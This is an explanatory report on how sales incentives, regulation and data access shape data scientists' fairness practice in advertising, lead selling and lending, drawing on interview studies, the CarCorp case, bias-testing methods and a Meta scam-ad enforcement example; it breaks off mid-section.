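# How commercial incentives in advertising and sales shape data scientists' fairness and ethics practice

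## Who builds advertising and sales models, and whom bias harms

Data scientists in advertising and sales build predictive models that firms use to choose who sees an offer, which product comes first on a page, which enquiry a salesperson follows up and, sometimes, what price a customer pays. The models learn from records of past customers, who are rarely a representative sample of the public, so a model can pass over women, older people or a racial minority even if nobody intended it. Practitioners (anyone who builds, runs or manages such models, including analysts and machine-learning engineers) are often best placed to notice the bias. But their employers earn money when the models produce sales, and correcting a bias may reduce sales, take time or upset a client.

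### Four kinds of employer

| Employer | What it sells | Who pays | What its data scientists build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising agency | The planning, writing and placing of campaigns | Client firms, by fee or as a share of the advertising budget | Audience selection: rules or lists that fix whom a campaign should reach |
| Retailer | Goods, and often credit or warranties alongside them | Shoppers | Product recommendations, discounts and prices, customer lists for campaigns |
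| Lead seller | Leads, which are records of possible customers | Lenders, insurers, colleges and other sellers, often per record | Lead scoring: estimates of how likely each person is to buy |
| Ad platform | Viewers' attention | Advertisers and agencies, per view, click or sale | Predictions of who will respond to an ad, and the systems that place it |

Real firms can fit more than one of these categories. For example, a large retailer that sells "sponsored" places in its own search results is also an ad platform. The column on who pays still matters, because agencies, lead sellers and ad platforms all take their money from someone other than the person the model ranks. A dissatisfied client can leave, and the staff will know why, but a person the model passed over usually never finds out.

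### One campaign, from the brief to the viewer

In a hypothetical case, a furniture chain wants 5,000 new holders of its store credit card and will spend at most $80 on advertising for each. It sends its agency this brief and a list of its most profitable cardholders.

That list may already be biased. If earlier campaigns ran mainly in prosperous suburbs, the best customers will come mainly from there. The retailer gains from every card it issues. Its analysts hold the purchase and repayment records, so they can check for this bias, and its marketing director can order a different list. But the analysts probably have no record of race. In *Big Data Discrimination*, a trade-press column from about 2014, the advertising lawyer Kibel observed that marketers may hesitate to collect new sensitive information just to check that their messages reach people evenly.

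The agency turns the list into targeting instructions: postcodes, age bands, interests, or a request that the platform find people who resemble the cardholders. Metaxa (2023) points out in *Bias and Discrimination in Digital Advertising*, a survey of the industry, that a choice of postcodes can act as a proxy for race or income. Agency staff can see these settings and can change them quickly if the client agrees. The results they receive are mostly totals: impressions (ads displayed), clicks, conversions (whatever action the advertiser counts as a success) and the cost of each conversion. A campaign can miss a whole group and still look excellent in such a report, and the agency keeps the account if each new card costs less than $80.

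The agency's buying software then bids for space on web pages, and an exchange runs an auction while each page loads. Website owners can set a minimum price and refuse some kinds of ad. A large social network does most of these jobs itself. Once the advertiser has set its targeting, the network's systems also choose which eligible people see the ad. This automated step, called ad delivery, can skew the audience towards one sex or race even when the targeting settings are neutral. Metaxa considers intermediaries the most likely source of unintended bias because their systems rely so heavily on automation and inference. Platform engineers can compare the people who were eligible with the people who saw the ad, at least for traits that the platform records or can estimate. They are also the only people in the chain who can change the delivery system, though the platform is paid regardless of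 who sees the ad.

The furniture chain may also get some of its customers by buying leads, in which case the lead seller's score determines who gets a phone call. The chain's analysts see only the records it bought, while the lead seller's staff can also see the ones they ranked too low to sell. The lead seller is paid when a buyer accepts a record.

The viewer, at the end of the chain, sees only her own screen, so a woman who never received the card offer knows of nothing to complain about.

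Because so many people and firms are involved, it is hard to assign blame for a bias even after someone has found it. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that Google searches for Black-sounding names were more likely to bring up a background-check company's ad suggesting an arrest record, including for people who had none. According to Metaxa, the company answered that it had given Google the same text for the same lists of last names. If that was true, the difference arose inside Google's system, but an outsider could not tell, and each firm had a reason to blame the other.

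### Bias, fairness and disparate impact

Suppose that 2,000 people, half of them women and half men, qualify for the store card, and that the budget covers 480 offers. The model ranks everyone by how likely they are to accept, and the offers go to 300 men and 180 women, or 30 per cent of the men and 18 per cent of the women. Fair-lending analysts divide the women's rate by the men's to get the adverse impact ratio, which is 0.60 here and would be 1.00 if both groups received offers at the same rate.

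*Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) uses "bias" for systematic errors or deviations in data or models that skew outcomes for certain groups, and "fairness" for whether those outcomes are ethically acceptable. Anyone with the counts can calculate the gap between 30 and 18 per cent, but deciding whether it is unfair takes an ethical argument. For example, a shop that advertises dresses only to women also has an uneven audience, but few people would object.

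The argument is harder because there are several standards of fairness. Group fairness means similar outcomes across groups, and individual fairness means similar treatment of similar people. Even group measures can conflict with each other. If women in the pool are less likely than men to want the card, equal offer rates will usually lead to unequal acceptance rates among those who get an offer, so someone has to choose which rate to equalize.

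The law uses narrower terms. In certain markets, it forbids discrimination based on protected characteristics, such as race, sex, age or disability. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of such a characteristic. Disparate impact means unequal effects on a protected group from a rule that does not mention the group. For example, the card model can produce its 0.60 without a column for sex.

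A gap alone has never been enough to break the law. Until this year, federal credit rules allowed a practice with unequal effects if it met a legitimate business need and no less unequal practice could reasonably meet that need as well. Suppose an analyst removes one variable and retrains the model, which then selects 260 men and 220 women. The ratio of women to men selected rises to 0.85, while expected acceptances fall from 96 to 95.

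For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people in and around American lending, including engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators. They found no agreement on whether a model that scores 95 does "as well" as one that scores 96. A few interviewees described teams that generated thousands of candidate models and took the fairest within 1 or 2 per cent of the best performance. Others described firms that would accept no loss of performance. The analyst's second model would have a good chance of being chosen at the first kind of firm and none at the second.

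### Strict law and weak law

American law is strictest about discrimination in housing, jobs and credit. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers renting, buying and mortgages, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers every aspect of a credit transaction. When an ad in these markets reaches a skewed audience, people left out may never apply for a home, job or loan. Being included can also harm people, as in "reverse redlining", where a lender targets a protected group with unusually bad loans.

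Protection against unintended bias in credit shrank in 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer finance, removed disparate impact from Regulation B, its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), describes a second change that directly affects advertising. The old rules covered "acts or practices" that discouraged people from applying, including targeted advertising. The new rules cover only statements and images, and encouraging one group does not count as discouraging people outside the intended audience. For the furniture chain's card, this may matter more than the loss of disparate impact, because leaving people out of an audience makes no statement to anyone. The NCLC, whose lawyers represent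 plaintiffs challenging the rule, expects more digital redlining as a result.

The statute remains in force, and courts have consistently read it to cover disparate impact, as Black and colleagues note. Two lawsuits seek to overturn the new rule. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the later one, which Rouzer (2026) announced on 29 October in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. State laws are unaffected. Mortgages also remain under the Fair Housing Act, so the change most affects credit cards, car finance and personal loans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).

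In housing, the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims in 2015. In January 2026, the federal housing department proposed dropping its own rules on them. According to Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, this would leave the protection in place but make it harder to enforce. In employment, Congress wrote the burdens of proof for such claims into the statute in 1991. No agency can repeal that, but agencies can stop bringing cases. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, ended its disparate-impact enforcement in August.

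No federal statute of comparable reach covers the price of a sofa or its position on a retail website. Older civil rights statutes apply to racial discrimination in contracts and property, but they require proof of intent. For shoppers, bias can mean a missed discount, slower service, a worse product at the top of the page or a higher personalised price. Each harm is usually small and hard for the shopper to detect, but it can recur with every purchase.

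Where the law is weak, practitioners also lack a definition of fairness to work from. Yan and colleagues interviewed 11 people at seven very large technology companies who build recommender systems, the software that ranks products or posts for each user, and found that fairness was harder to define where no rule applied. For instance, racial discrimination is illegal in a system that recommends jobs but legal in one that recommends dates.

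### Noticing, reporting and fixing

When a practitioner suspects bias, testing for it, reporting it and getting it fixed are separate steps, and a firm can manage one without the others.

Many lenders bar the people who build models from seeing customers' race, for fear that someone will use it in a model, and have a separate team test for bias. One engineer told Black and colleagues that modellers could not see the bad test results and were only told to change the model, so they did not know what to change. The engineer added that even after testers report bias, an executive may decide that a fairer model is not worth its cost, keep the original and accept the legal risk.

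At the recommender companies, by contrast, the builders looked for bias themselves, using measures they had devised, and the fairness team typically came in only after launch. But the last step had much the same weakness, because most of the people Yan and colleagues interviewed could choose whether to act on that team's advice. One said that they would normally just remove a single variable if asked, but that anything needing a lot of work called for a broader discussion.

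Such choices depend on incentives in a broad sense, which include not only pay and promotion but also job security, a client's approval, legal risk and professional pride. Pride can be a strong incentive. One engineer in the lending study wanted data scientists to design fairness in from the start, and said they left partly because they had made little headway.

Lenders mentioned legal risk more than any other incentive. One of their lawyers said that without it, "we wouldn't even do this review". The lenders worried less about lawsuits than about examiners, who inspect them routinely whether or not anyone has complained. Employment law has no equivalent routine inspections. The federal agency that enforces it relies almost entirely on complaints, and people who never saw a job advert are unlikely to complain.

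The same risk can also discourage practitioners from looking for bias. Another lawyer in the study warned that testing without a legal duty to test could expose a firm to more liability. The new credit rule may add to that worry because claims under it will depend on evidence of intent, such as emails and other documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). If an analyst warned in writing that a variable tracks race and the firm didn't change the model, a plaintiff would probably want that warning as evidence. It is unknown whether firms have begun to discourage such memos.

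Research on these choices has concentrated on large technology companies. For *Improving fairness in machine learning systems*, Holstein and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 practitioners at 10 major companies and surveyed another 267 across the industry. Many interview studies have followed. For example, in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) asked practitioners and outside consultants whether they could get the demographic data needed to test for bias. Black and colleagues have now studied lending, but their study included no small lenders, and they conducted the interviews before the new rule. Outside tests of advertising have concentrated on Facebook, and have mostly examined bias by gender, less often by race or age.

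Researchers have paid very little attention to agencies, ordinary retailers and lead sellers. Evidence from a technology company with a fairness team, or from a bank that expects regulators to examine it, may not apply to an agency that has no such team and expects no examination. The pressure to leave a profitable model alone is probably greater at such an agency, but that is a guess based on how these firms earn their money, and nobody seems to have interviewed enough of their data scientists to check it.

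## How a sales goal becomes a prediction, and where bias enters

A sales manager may want better customers, but a model can only learn to predict something the firm has on record, such as a purchase, a repayment or a credit score. The team building the model therefore has to choose an outcome for it to predict, called the target variable. If the firm has no record of the outcome it cares about, the team chooses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for that outcome. The team makes these choices before it has a model to test for bias, and they can determine which applicants the finished model favours.

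In *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), Passi and Barocas follow one such choice at a firm they call CarCorp, which sold leads to car dealers. One of them worked as a data scientist at CarCorp's parent, a large American e-commerce company, from June to November 2017. While there, the researcher conducted more than 50 interviews with data scientists, managers, analysts and executives, and took more than 400 pages of field notes. The notes include conversations in which the team made its decisions, so the account doesn't rest only on what people remembered afterwards.

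### From "lead quality" to a credit score of 500

The people in CarCorp's records needed "special financing" for a car because they had low credit scores (300 to 600) or little credit history. They submitted their details, mostly online, so that interested dealers could contact them, and the dealers paid CarCorp for these leads. The company processed nearly two million leads in 2017.

The firm's project manager wanted to use data science to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. People at the firm disagreed about what quality meant. Some judged a lead by the applicant's salary, others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. The business team did agree that a good lead brought the dealer business, which meant an applicant the dealer could finance. Since dealers had different approval rules, the task became matching each applicant with the dealer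 that the model predicted was most likely to approve a loan.

A model can only learn this from past approvals and refusals. Few dealers shared this data with CarCorp because they had little to gain. The data scientists told the business team to invest in collecting it, and meanwhile the two teams looked for something else to predict.

They settled on credit scores. A business analyst explained why with the example of two applicants who had the same age, income and housing payment but very different scores. A dealer could finance one and not the other, and CarCorp could not tell which. If it kept sending a dealer applicants with poor scores, the dealer would probably leave.

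The Fair Credit Reporting Act barred CarCorp from getting an applicant's exact credit score without explicit consent, and applicants had no reason to consent, since CarCorp made no lending decisions. It did have approximate scores for about a tenth of its leads, supplied by business partners or by the agencies that sold it the records. The team hoped to train a model on those leads and estimate scores for the rest. But the approximate scores came as overlapping ranges. For example, one partner might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500.

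The analysts then simplified the problem. Market research and some word of mouth in the trade indicated that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the model now had to predict only whether an applicant's score was above or below 500. This removed most of the overlapping ranges, but a great many applicants were in the 476 to 525 range and could still be on either side of the line. The data scientist tried several ways to separate them, and his best accuracy was slightly better than a coin flip.

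He also tried free tax data on incomes and housing costs by zip code. This data may be a proxy for race, but the team's only recorded verdict on it was that it did not improve the model. Experian, a credit bureau, sold better data, but he couldn't tell whether it would help until the firm bought it. The firm decided not to buy it, and halted the project two months later.

By then the proxy had largely replaced the goal. The business analyst blamed the failure on the difficulty of telling low credit scores apart, since people have bad credit for many reasons. Passi and Barocas note that he was no longer talking about the difficulty of defining a good lead.

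The case is evidence about how a firm picks a target. Because CarCorp never used the model, we can't know how many borrowers it would have shut out, or whether they would have been disproportionately women or Black. Passi and Barocas say they saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the parent company, but they report only this one in detail.

### Whose idea of quality

Every definition of quality that CarCorp considered took the dealer's perspective, and the firm wanted to please dealers because they paid it. According to Passi and Barocas, people who need special financing often don't know what credit is available to them and find it hard to negotiate an interest rate. These borrowers would probably have defined a good match as a dealer who approves the loan at the lowest rate and on terms they can keep up.

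A model built for that purpose would rank dealers for each borrower, instead of borrowers for each dealer. To train it, CarCorp would have needed the rates dealers charged and the borrowers' repayment records. Dealers would not even share their approvals, and those with high rates would have had a strong reason to keep the rates private. The model would also have sent customers away from the most expensive dealers, who might then have stopped buying leads, which the project was meant to prevent.

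The two sides share some interests, since a borrower gains little from a call by a dealer who will refuse the loan. But CarCorp's choice between the two targets it considered still mattered to borrowers. Under matching, nearly every applicant has a chance with some dealer, but the model learns from dealers' past decisions, including any prejudice in them. The 500 threshold doesn't use those decisions, so it might bring dealers some applicants of a kind they used to turn away. But it excludes everyone below 500, including people whom some dealers would have financed. Passi and Barocas think that which target is fairer depends on whether one cares more about borrowers' chances of getting a loan or about correcting the dealers' existing bias.

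### Two targets and eight applicants

An invented example shows how much can depend on what a model is built to predict. Suppose a dealer will buy four of eight leads. The dealer has favoured people with long full-time employment, even those with poor credit, and more men than women in the area have that work history. The lead seller builds one model to predict the dealer's approval and another to predict a credit score above 500.

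| Applicant | Sex | Chance that the dealer approves | Chance that the score is above 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | Man | 80% | 75% |
| Ben | Man | 70% | 45% |
| Carl | Man | 65% | 40% |
| Dev | Man | 35% | 30% |
| Erin | Woman | 60% | 85% |
| Fay | Woman | 55% | 80% |
| Gail | Woman | 50% | 70% |
| Hana | Woman | 30% | 35% |

If the seller ranks people by the dealer's likely approval, it sends Alan, Ben, Carl and Erin, three men and one woman. If it ranks them by credit score, it sends Erin, Fay, Alan and Gail, three women and one man. Neither model needs sex as an input. Both targets are defensible, since the dealer's approval is what the client is paying for, and a credit score is a standard measure of risk that the dealer's habits can't distort.

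Both models may also be equally accurate. If the dealer approves 80 per cent of people like Alan and 55 per cent of people like Fay, the approval model's predictions are correct, and no accuracy test will reveal a problem.

The gap here arises because the predicted outcome is unevenly spread between men and women. Passi and Barocas describe two other ways a target can produce bias. First, the firm may have recorded the outcome less accurately for one group. For example, if salespeople wrote off some women without checking their credit, the records would list those women as people the dealer could not finance. This error is very hard to find because the data used to test the model contains it too. Second, the available data may predict the outcome less well for one group, so the model makes more mistakes about its members.

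A team that looks for bias only in the finished model may never reconsider what the model is trained to predict. Most of the participants whom Black and colleagues asked about fixing biased lending models said their main method was to remove one input at a time and retrain. This changes the information the model uses about each applicant but not the outcome it predicts.

### Fieldwork since CarCorp

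Other data scientists choose their targets in much the same way. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare. One who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the data already available. Guerdan and colleagues call this "swapping" and classify what happened at CarCorp as another instance.

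Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees were often strict about accuracy but flexible about whether the target measured the right thing. One used a cut-off of 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, to decide whether a project should go ahead. The researchers think this is because a single number can sum up accuracy, whereas judging a target takes several kinds of evidence. If so, a struggling team will tend to choose whatever target it can predict. The researchers suggest that teams set a minimum standard for every criterion before they start, so that they can't quietly relax one later.

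None of these 15 people worked in sales, where a client must also accept the choice. *How online advertising targets consumers*, a study of the audience planners who decide whom a campaign should reach, found that planners judge a category by how efficient it is and how easily they can communicate and explain it. This helps explain why demographic categories have lasted even though machine learning was supposed to replace them. A planner can tell a client that a campaign is for women aged 25 to 40, but may struggle to describe a group that an algorithm assembled. Persuasion seems to be a large part of the job in marketing analytics too. *Marketing Science Fictions* (Cluley, 2024), an ethnography of that work, has whole chapters on telling stories about numbers and on presenting research.

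An easily explained target has some advantages for fairness because a client or lawyer can see what it is. But it can also keep firms using sex and age as sales categories, even when they never use them to check who is being left out.

### The data needed to check for bias

The seller in the example can count the men and women on each shortlist only if it knows each person's gender. *Engaging the Ethics of Data Science in Practice* (Barocas and Boyd, 2017), a column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, describes a data scientist who was unsure whether to "know" the gender of the people in his model. Knowing it would let him test for gender bias, but not knowing it would let him say that gender had played no part. The seller in the eight-person example could truthfully make the same claim and still send one woman and three men.

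Most practitioners don't get to make that choice for race. Andrus and colleagues interviewed 38 people at 26 organizations for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, and almost all of them called access to demographic data a significant barrier. Companies that collected their own data nearly always had gender and age, but few had race outside hiring, healthcare and some financial services. Firms that sold to other businesses generally had very little sensitive data, which suggests that agencies may lack it too. Only two of the 38 worked in advertising technology, and both had legal or policy jobs.

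Privacy law was one reason. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include race but not gender or age. Few interviewees thought the GDPR banned collecting data on race altogether, but their companies usually avoided the risk, even though most were in the United States. The GDPR also encourages firms to collect no more data than they need, and a team that only suspects a bias finds it hard to prove that it needs the data.

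Company lawyers, like some in lending, worried that a finding of bias might come out in a lawsuit, especially if the firm had no plan to fix it. Some practitioners feared that customers who already distrusted the company would resent a question about their race. In one case, researchers found that a product failed a particular group, and a policy team asked why they had tested for it at all, since the company had no policy on the matter.

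The law is only part of the obstacle to testing for bias. During Andrus and colleagues' study, the British data regulator published guidance on using special category data legally for this purpose. Yet in 2023 the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation still named the lack of reliable demographic data as a major barrier, according to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026).

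The engineers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed at large technology companies had a much better opinion of their lawyers, who told them at the start of a project which sensitive attributes to leave out. The two views may be compatible. Leaving an attribute out is easy when building a model and feels like compliance, but the lawyers become an obstacle when someone wants the attribute back to run a test.

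### Testing without asking people their race

Lenders avoid the problem by estimating applicants' race and ethnicity. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) combines a person's surname and address with census tables to estimate the probability that the person belongs to each of six racial and ethnic groups. An analyst then counts each person in every group, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose that four applicants have a 90, 60, 20 and 10 per cent chance of being Black, and that a model selects all but the first. The estimated selection rate for Black applicants is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1), or 50 per cent. For everyone else it is (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.9) ÷ (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.9), or about 95 per cent. The same calculation can reveal a large gap when applied to thousands of people, though a result from four means very little.

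The CFPB indicated in a white paper that lenders could use BISG, and many took that as permission. Black and colleagues think its acceptance has also given lenders a reason not to ask borrowers their race. A lender that collects demographic data takes on a legal duty to test it for discrimination, so estimating race with BISG can be cheaper and carry less legal risk. At one institution, modellers could run an automatic bias check without seeing anyone's race. The institution limited the number of runs because a modeller who ran the check 150 times might work out the hidden data from the results.

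*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn knows the race of only about 6 per cent of its American members, who volunteered it in a survey. The company tried to correct statistically for members choosing whether to answer. The correction gave the right direction of bias but did not reliably estimate its size, so LinkedIn built a system that combines the survey answers with BISG.

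Before the survey answers enter the calculation, the system randomly changes some of them, so nobody can be sure what any one member said. The responsible AI team holds the race estimates, and the product team holds the model's scores and results. Both teams encrypt their data, and the system matches and totals the records without decrypting them. The product team can decrypt only the final totals, and the system then deletes the data on individuals. LinkedIn uses this method on systems that rank people and content for its members.

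A company that can afford its own cryptographers can sometimes test for bias without compromising privacy. A lead seller could start with a simpler method, BISG, which requires little more than the names and addresses that CarCorp's records contained. An agency that receives only campaign totals could not use it. BISG also has known weaknesses, including its narrow racial categories, and Osoba and colleagues still require legal approval for each use and prohibit some measurements entirely.

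Even where the data exists, someone has to approve the bias analysis. Andrus and colleagues interviewed practitioners, several of whom had to justify bias analyses, or requests for better data, by promising to improve key performance indicators (KPIs), the numbers a firm uses to judge a team or product. Often the fix they proposed was unrelated to those numbers, so they had to argue in general terms that the company would benefit from serving some group better. If that argument failed, the company might abandon the work.

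The eight applicants show why this test is so hard to pass. If the seller's KPI is dealer approvals, Alan, Ben, Carl and Erin should produce 2.75 on average, and the shortlist with three women should produce 2.45. By switching, the seller would lose 11 per cent of its approvals, and a team with bonuses tied to approvals would notice. But if the KPI were the number of applicants with scores above 500, the shortlist with three women would do better, averaging 3.10 against 2.45. A KPI that matches the target will nearly always favour the model trained on that target, so requiring a bias analysis to improve the KPI comes close to assuming that the target was right.

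### Indifferent, or never asked?

Barocas and Boyd argue that data scientists are more careful about the people their models affect than critics often assume. The data scientists they interviewed worried about where their data came from, whether it covered everyone it should and what error rate they could defend. But the interviewees described this as being good at their job, and when asked about ethics directly, many replied that "this is not my area". The column is an opinion piece and doesn't give the number of interviewees, so it can't establish how common this attitude is.

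CarCorp fits the description quite well. Its staff distrusted unreliable data, argued about definitions and refused to pretend that a bad model worked. Yet Passi and Barocas found that the staff "did not explicitly debate the ethical implications" of what they were building. The 500 threshold was introduced to tidy up overlapping ranges, but it would have removed many people from consideration for a loan.

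Sometimes practitioners treat an ethical question as a technical one. Asked to define fairness, one practitioner interviewed for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) said that a model is fair if its accuracy is above 80 per cent. Someone who believes this may care a great deal about fairness and still approve either of the shortlists above without checking how many women are on it.

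Practitioners do sometimes see these choices as ethical ones. Some of the data scientists in the study by Guerdan and colleagues held a target to a stricter standard when they thought the people affected had more at stake. One stopped a coeliac disease project that had momentum and support. Its model predicted test results well, but the only patients with test results were those who had already looked ill to a doctor. The practitioners in the study by Andrus and colleagues also saw the problem clearly, but their employers would not give them the data. However, Andrus and colleagues deliberately sought people involved in fairness work or familiar with the rules on demographic data, so they probably met few who were indifferent.

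Indifference is also hard to rule out at CarCorp. People may fail to raise a question because it hasn't occurred to them or because they can guess that the answer would be inconvenient, and an outside observer can't tell which.

Still, the simpler explanation seems more likely in that case. The staff had no figures broken down by sex or race, their manager had asked for leads that dealers would pay for, and each change of target solved an immediate practical problem. Teams make many such decisions before they know whether a project will work, and rarely revisit them once it does.

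## What performance metrics reward

A team that has settled on a target still has to divide its time between raising sales and checking whom the model leaves out. Usually only the sales count towards a KPI. Economists generally expect people in this position to shift effort away from the uncounted task.

### Two tasks and one bonus

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies employees who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. If the employer pays for performance on the measured tasks, employees take effort away from the rest. The paper introduces the problem with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect whatever the tests didn't cover, such as creative thinking.

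In a simple example, an analyst splits 40 hours a week between sales work (s) and bias checks (f). Her firm pays a bonus of b per unit of sales, and s hours of work produce 2√s units. Sales grow more slowly as she adds hours because the first improvements to a model are usually the easiest. The firm pays nothing for bias checks, but she thinks they matter and values each hour of them at 1. She therefore chooses the split that maximises 2b√s + f.

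One more hour of sales work adds about b/√s to that total, and one more hour of checks adds 1. She keeps moving hours into sales until the two gains are equal, which happens when s = b².

| Bonus rate (b) | Hours on sales work | Hours on bias checks | Sales (2√s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 15 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 36 | 4 | 12.0 |
| 7 | 40 | 0 | 12.6 |

At a rate of 7, b² is 49, which is more hours than she has, so she spends all 40 on sales.

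The rise from 5 to 6 increases sales by a fifth and cuts her checking time by almost three-quarters. She values an hour of checking at 1 whether she does fifteen hours or none, so her manager would be wrong to conclude from the missing checks that she doesn't care about bias.

Holmstrom and Milgrom used their model to explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it can measure one task well and its staff would respond strongly to a bonus. In the example, cutting the rate from 6 back to 5 recovers 11 hours of checks without anyone having to measure them, but it also reduces sales by a sixth.

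The prediction assumes that the two tasks compete for time. But a fairness check can also increase sales, for instance by showing that the model underrates women who would have bought. A sales bonus would then encourage some checking, although the analyst can't know whether a check will increase sales until she has done it. A firm can also assign the checks to someone who has no sales bonus. Many lenders do this, though it can prevent the modellers from seeing the test results.

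### An experiment on 400 engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the effects of incentives, data and advice in *Biased Programmers?* (2020), a randomised experiment on about 400 machine-learning engineers. Roughly four-fifths were students in a university bootcamp, who did the task as graded homework, and the rest were freelancers from an online platform. Each engineer built a model to predict people's maths test scores from the kind of personal details that appear on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 people who were not in the training data.

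The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. Three received training data with a realistic bias against women, and one received a representative sample.

| Training data | Help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | None | Comparison group |
| Representative | None | Less bias, more hours of work and a stronger response to incentives |
| Biased | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, mainly because errors were less scattered; little of the gain came from less bias |
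| Biased | The reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting skewed samples | Less bias among engineers who understood the paper; most didn't follow it, and their models were worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder |

Cowgill and colleagues could measure bias unusually well. They had everyone's real test score, so they could see whom a model underestimated. They also compared the models' predictions for pairs of imaginary candidates who were identical except for gender.

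Biased data was the main cause of biased predictions. But about a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives when they had it. Effort probably seems more worthwhile to them when the data is good enough for it to improve the model. If so, a firm that offers a bonus for better models but won't pay for better data will get less from the bonus.

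Women, members of minorities and engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias did not write detectably fairer code, though only about 5 per cent of the engineers were Black or Latino, too few to show much about those groups. Men's errors tended to resemble other men's, so averaging a man's model with a woman's improved accuracy.

Whether these findings apply to sales depends partly on the incentives used in the trial, which its registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's *Biased Programmers?* (2019), describes. Students had to reach either a lower or a higher level of accuracy to pass, and could earn a smaller or larger amount of extra credit. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses. Because the researchers always measured accuracy on a representative group of people, a model that underestimated women scored lower, so the incentive for accuracy was also an incentive against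 this kind of bias.

A sales KPI seldom works like that, because a firm sees results only for the people it approached. If the furniture chain's model never offers the store card to a woman who would have accepted, the report doesn't show a lost sale. The maths task also had a right answer for every person, with no client and no revenue at risk. The typical bootcamp student had less than a year of work experience. Experienced staff might make better use of technical advice, but sales targets would compete for their attention, and most of the students ignored the advice even though their grade depended on the result.

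Metrics can also influence which results people check. Ferman and Finamor (2025) gave applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation a coding task designed so that a simple error would produce either an expected or an unexpected result. Applicants were almost 20 per cent more likely to catch the error when the result was unexpected. A campaign that reaches its sales target produces the expected result, so an analyst has little reason to look for a mistake that left out a group.

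### How much of the week goes to fairness

The experiment can't show how practitioners divide their time at work, but Yan and colleagues interviewed 11 people at large technology companies about this. All of them said they spent 10 per cent or less of their time on fairness, and more than half on building and validating models. Ten per cent of a 40-hour week is four hours, which happens to be what the analyst in the example, whose situation resembles theirs, has left at a bonus rate of 6. Every interviewee felt a personal interest in fairness and an explicit requirement to work on it, yet management gave it little weight in judging projects.

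Most participants were neutral about having more time for fairness. One wanted more time but accepted the allocation because, from the organisation's point of view, "improving 'important' metrics brings more impact". Another said a previous employer's platform had done too little harm to justify spending half the team's time on bias.

Before launch, the engineers guess where bias might come from, test their guesses and search by hand for odd results. The fairness team's advice usually arrives after launch. By then the engineers are on call to keep the system running, and they don't treat a fairness problem as an emergency.

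Because they own the system, most of the engineers can also decline the fairness team's advice. A ready-made correction from academic research can seem too risky to apply to a live product. One engineer said, "If the model performance drops a lot, it is a disaster." Company lawyers had more influence than the fairness team. The engineers treated the lawyers' refusals as final, and several wished the fairness team had equally clear rules. A firm prohibition has an advantage over a bonus here because nobody has to weigh it against the sales figures each week.

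The study doesn't show how much engagement or revenue these companies would give up for fairness, because the researchers told participants not to reveal confidential information such as revenue. It doesn't identify the "important" metrics either. The ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) had similar trouble competing with North Star metrics, the single company-wide numbers that every team has to raise. Yan and colleagues' interviews also date from 2022, and people who agree to discuss fairness probably care about it more than most. If so, the usual share of time may be even lower than 10 per cent.

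A shortage of fairness metrics no longer seems to be the main problem at such companies. In the earlier study by Holstein and colleagues, most interviewees said their teams had no fairness metrics to track progress. The engineers in the study by Yan and colleagues typically wrote more than five new ones per project. But these were for their own use, often with too little documentation for anyone to reuse them, and the engineers' performance reviews apparently didn't depend on the results.

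### Meta's limit on the cost of removing scam ads

A firm can also decide directly how much revenue its safety work may cost. The best-documented case is Meta's policing of scam advertisements. It concerns fraud rather than bias against a group, but staff faced a similar choice between protecting users and protecting income.

On 6 November 2025, Reuters published Jeff Horwitz's investigation of internal Meta documents. The full text is on The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. According to one document, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its total revenue, or about $135 million. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific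 revenue guardrails." The limit included revenue lost when the team blocked honest advertisers by mistake.

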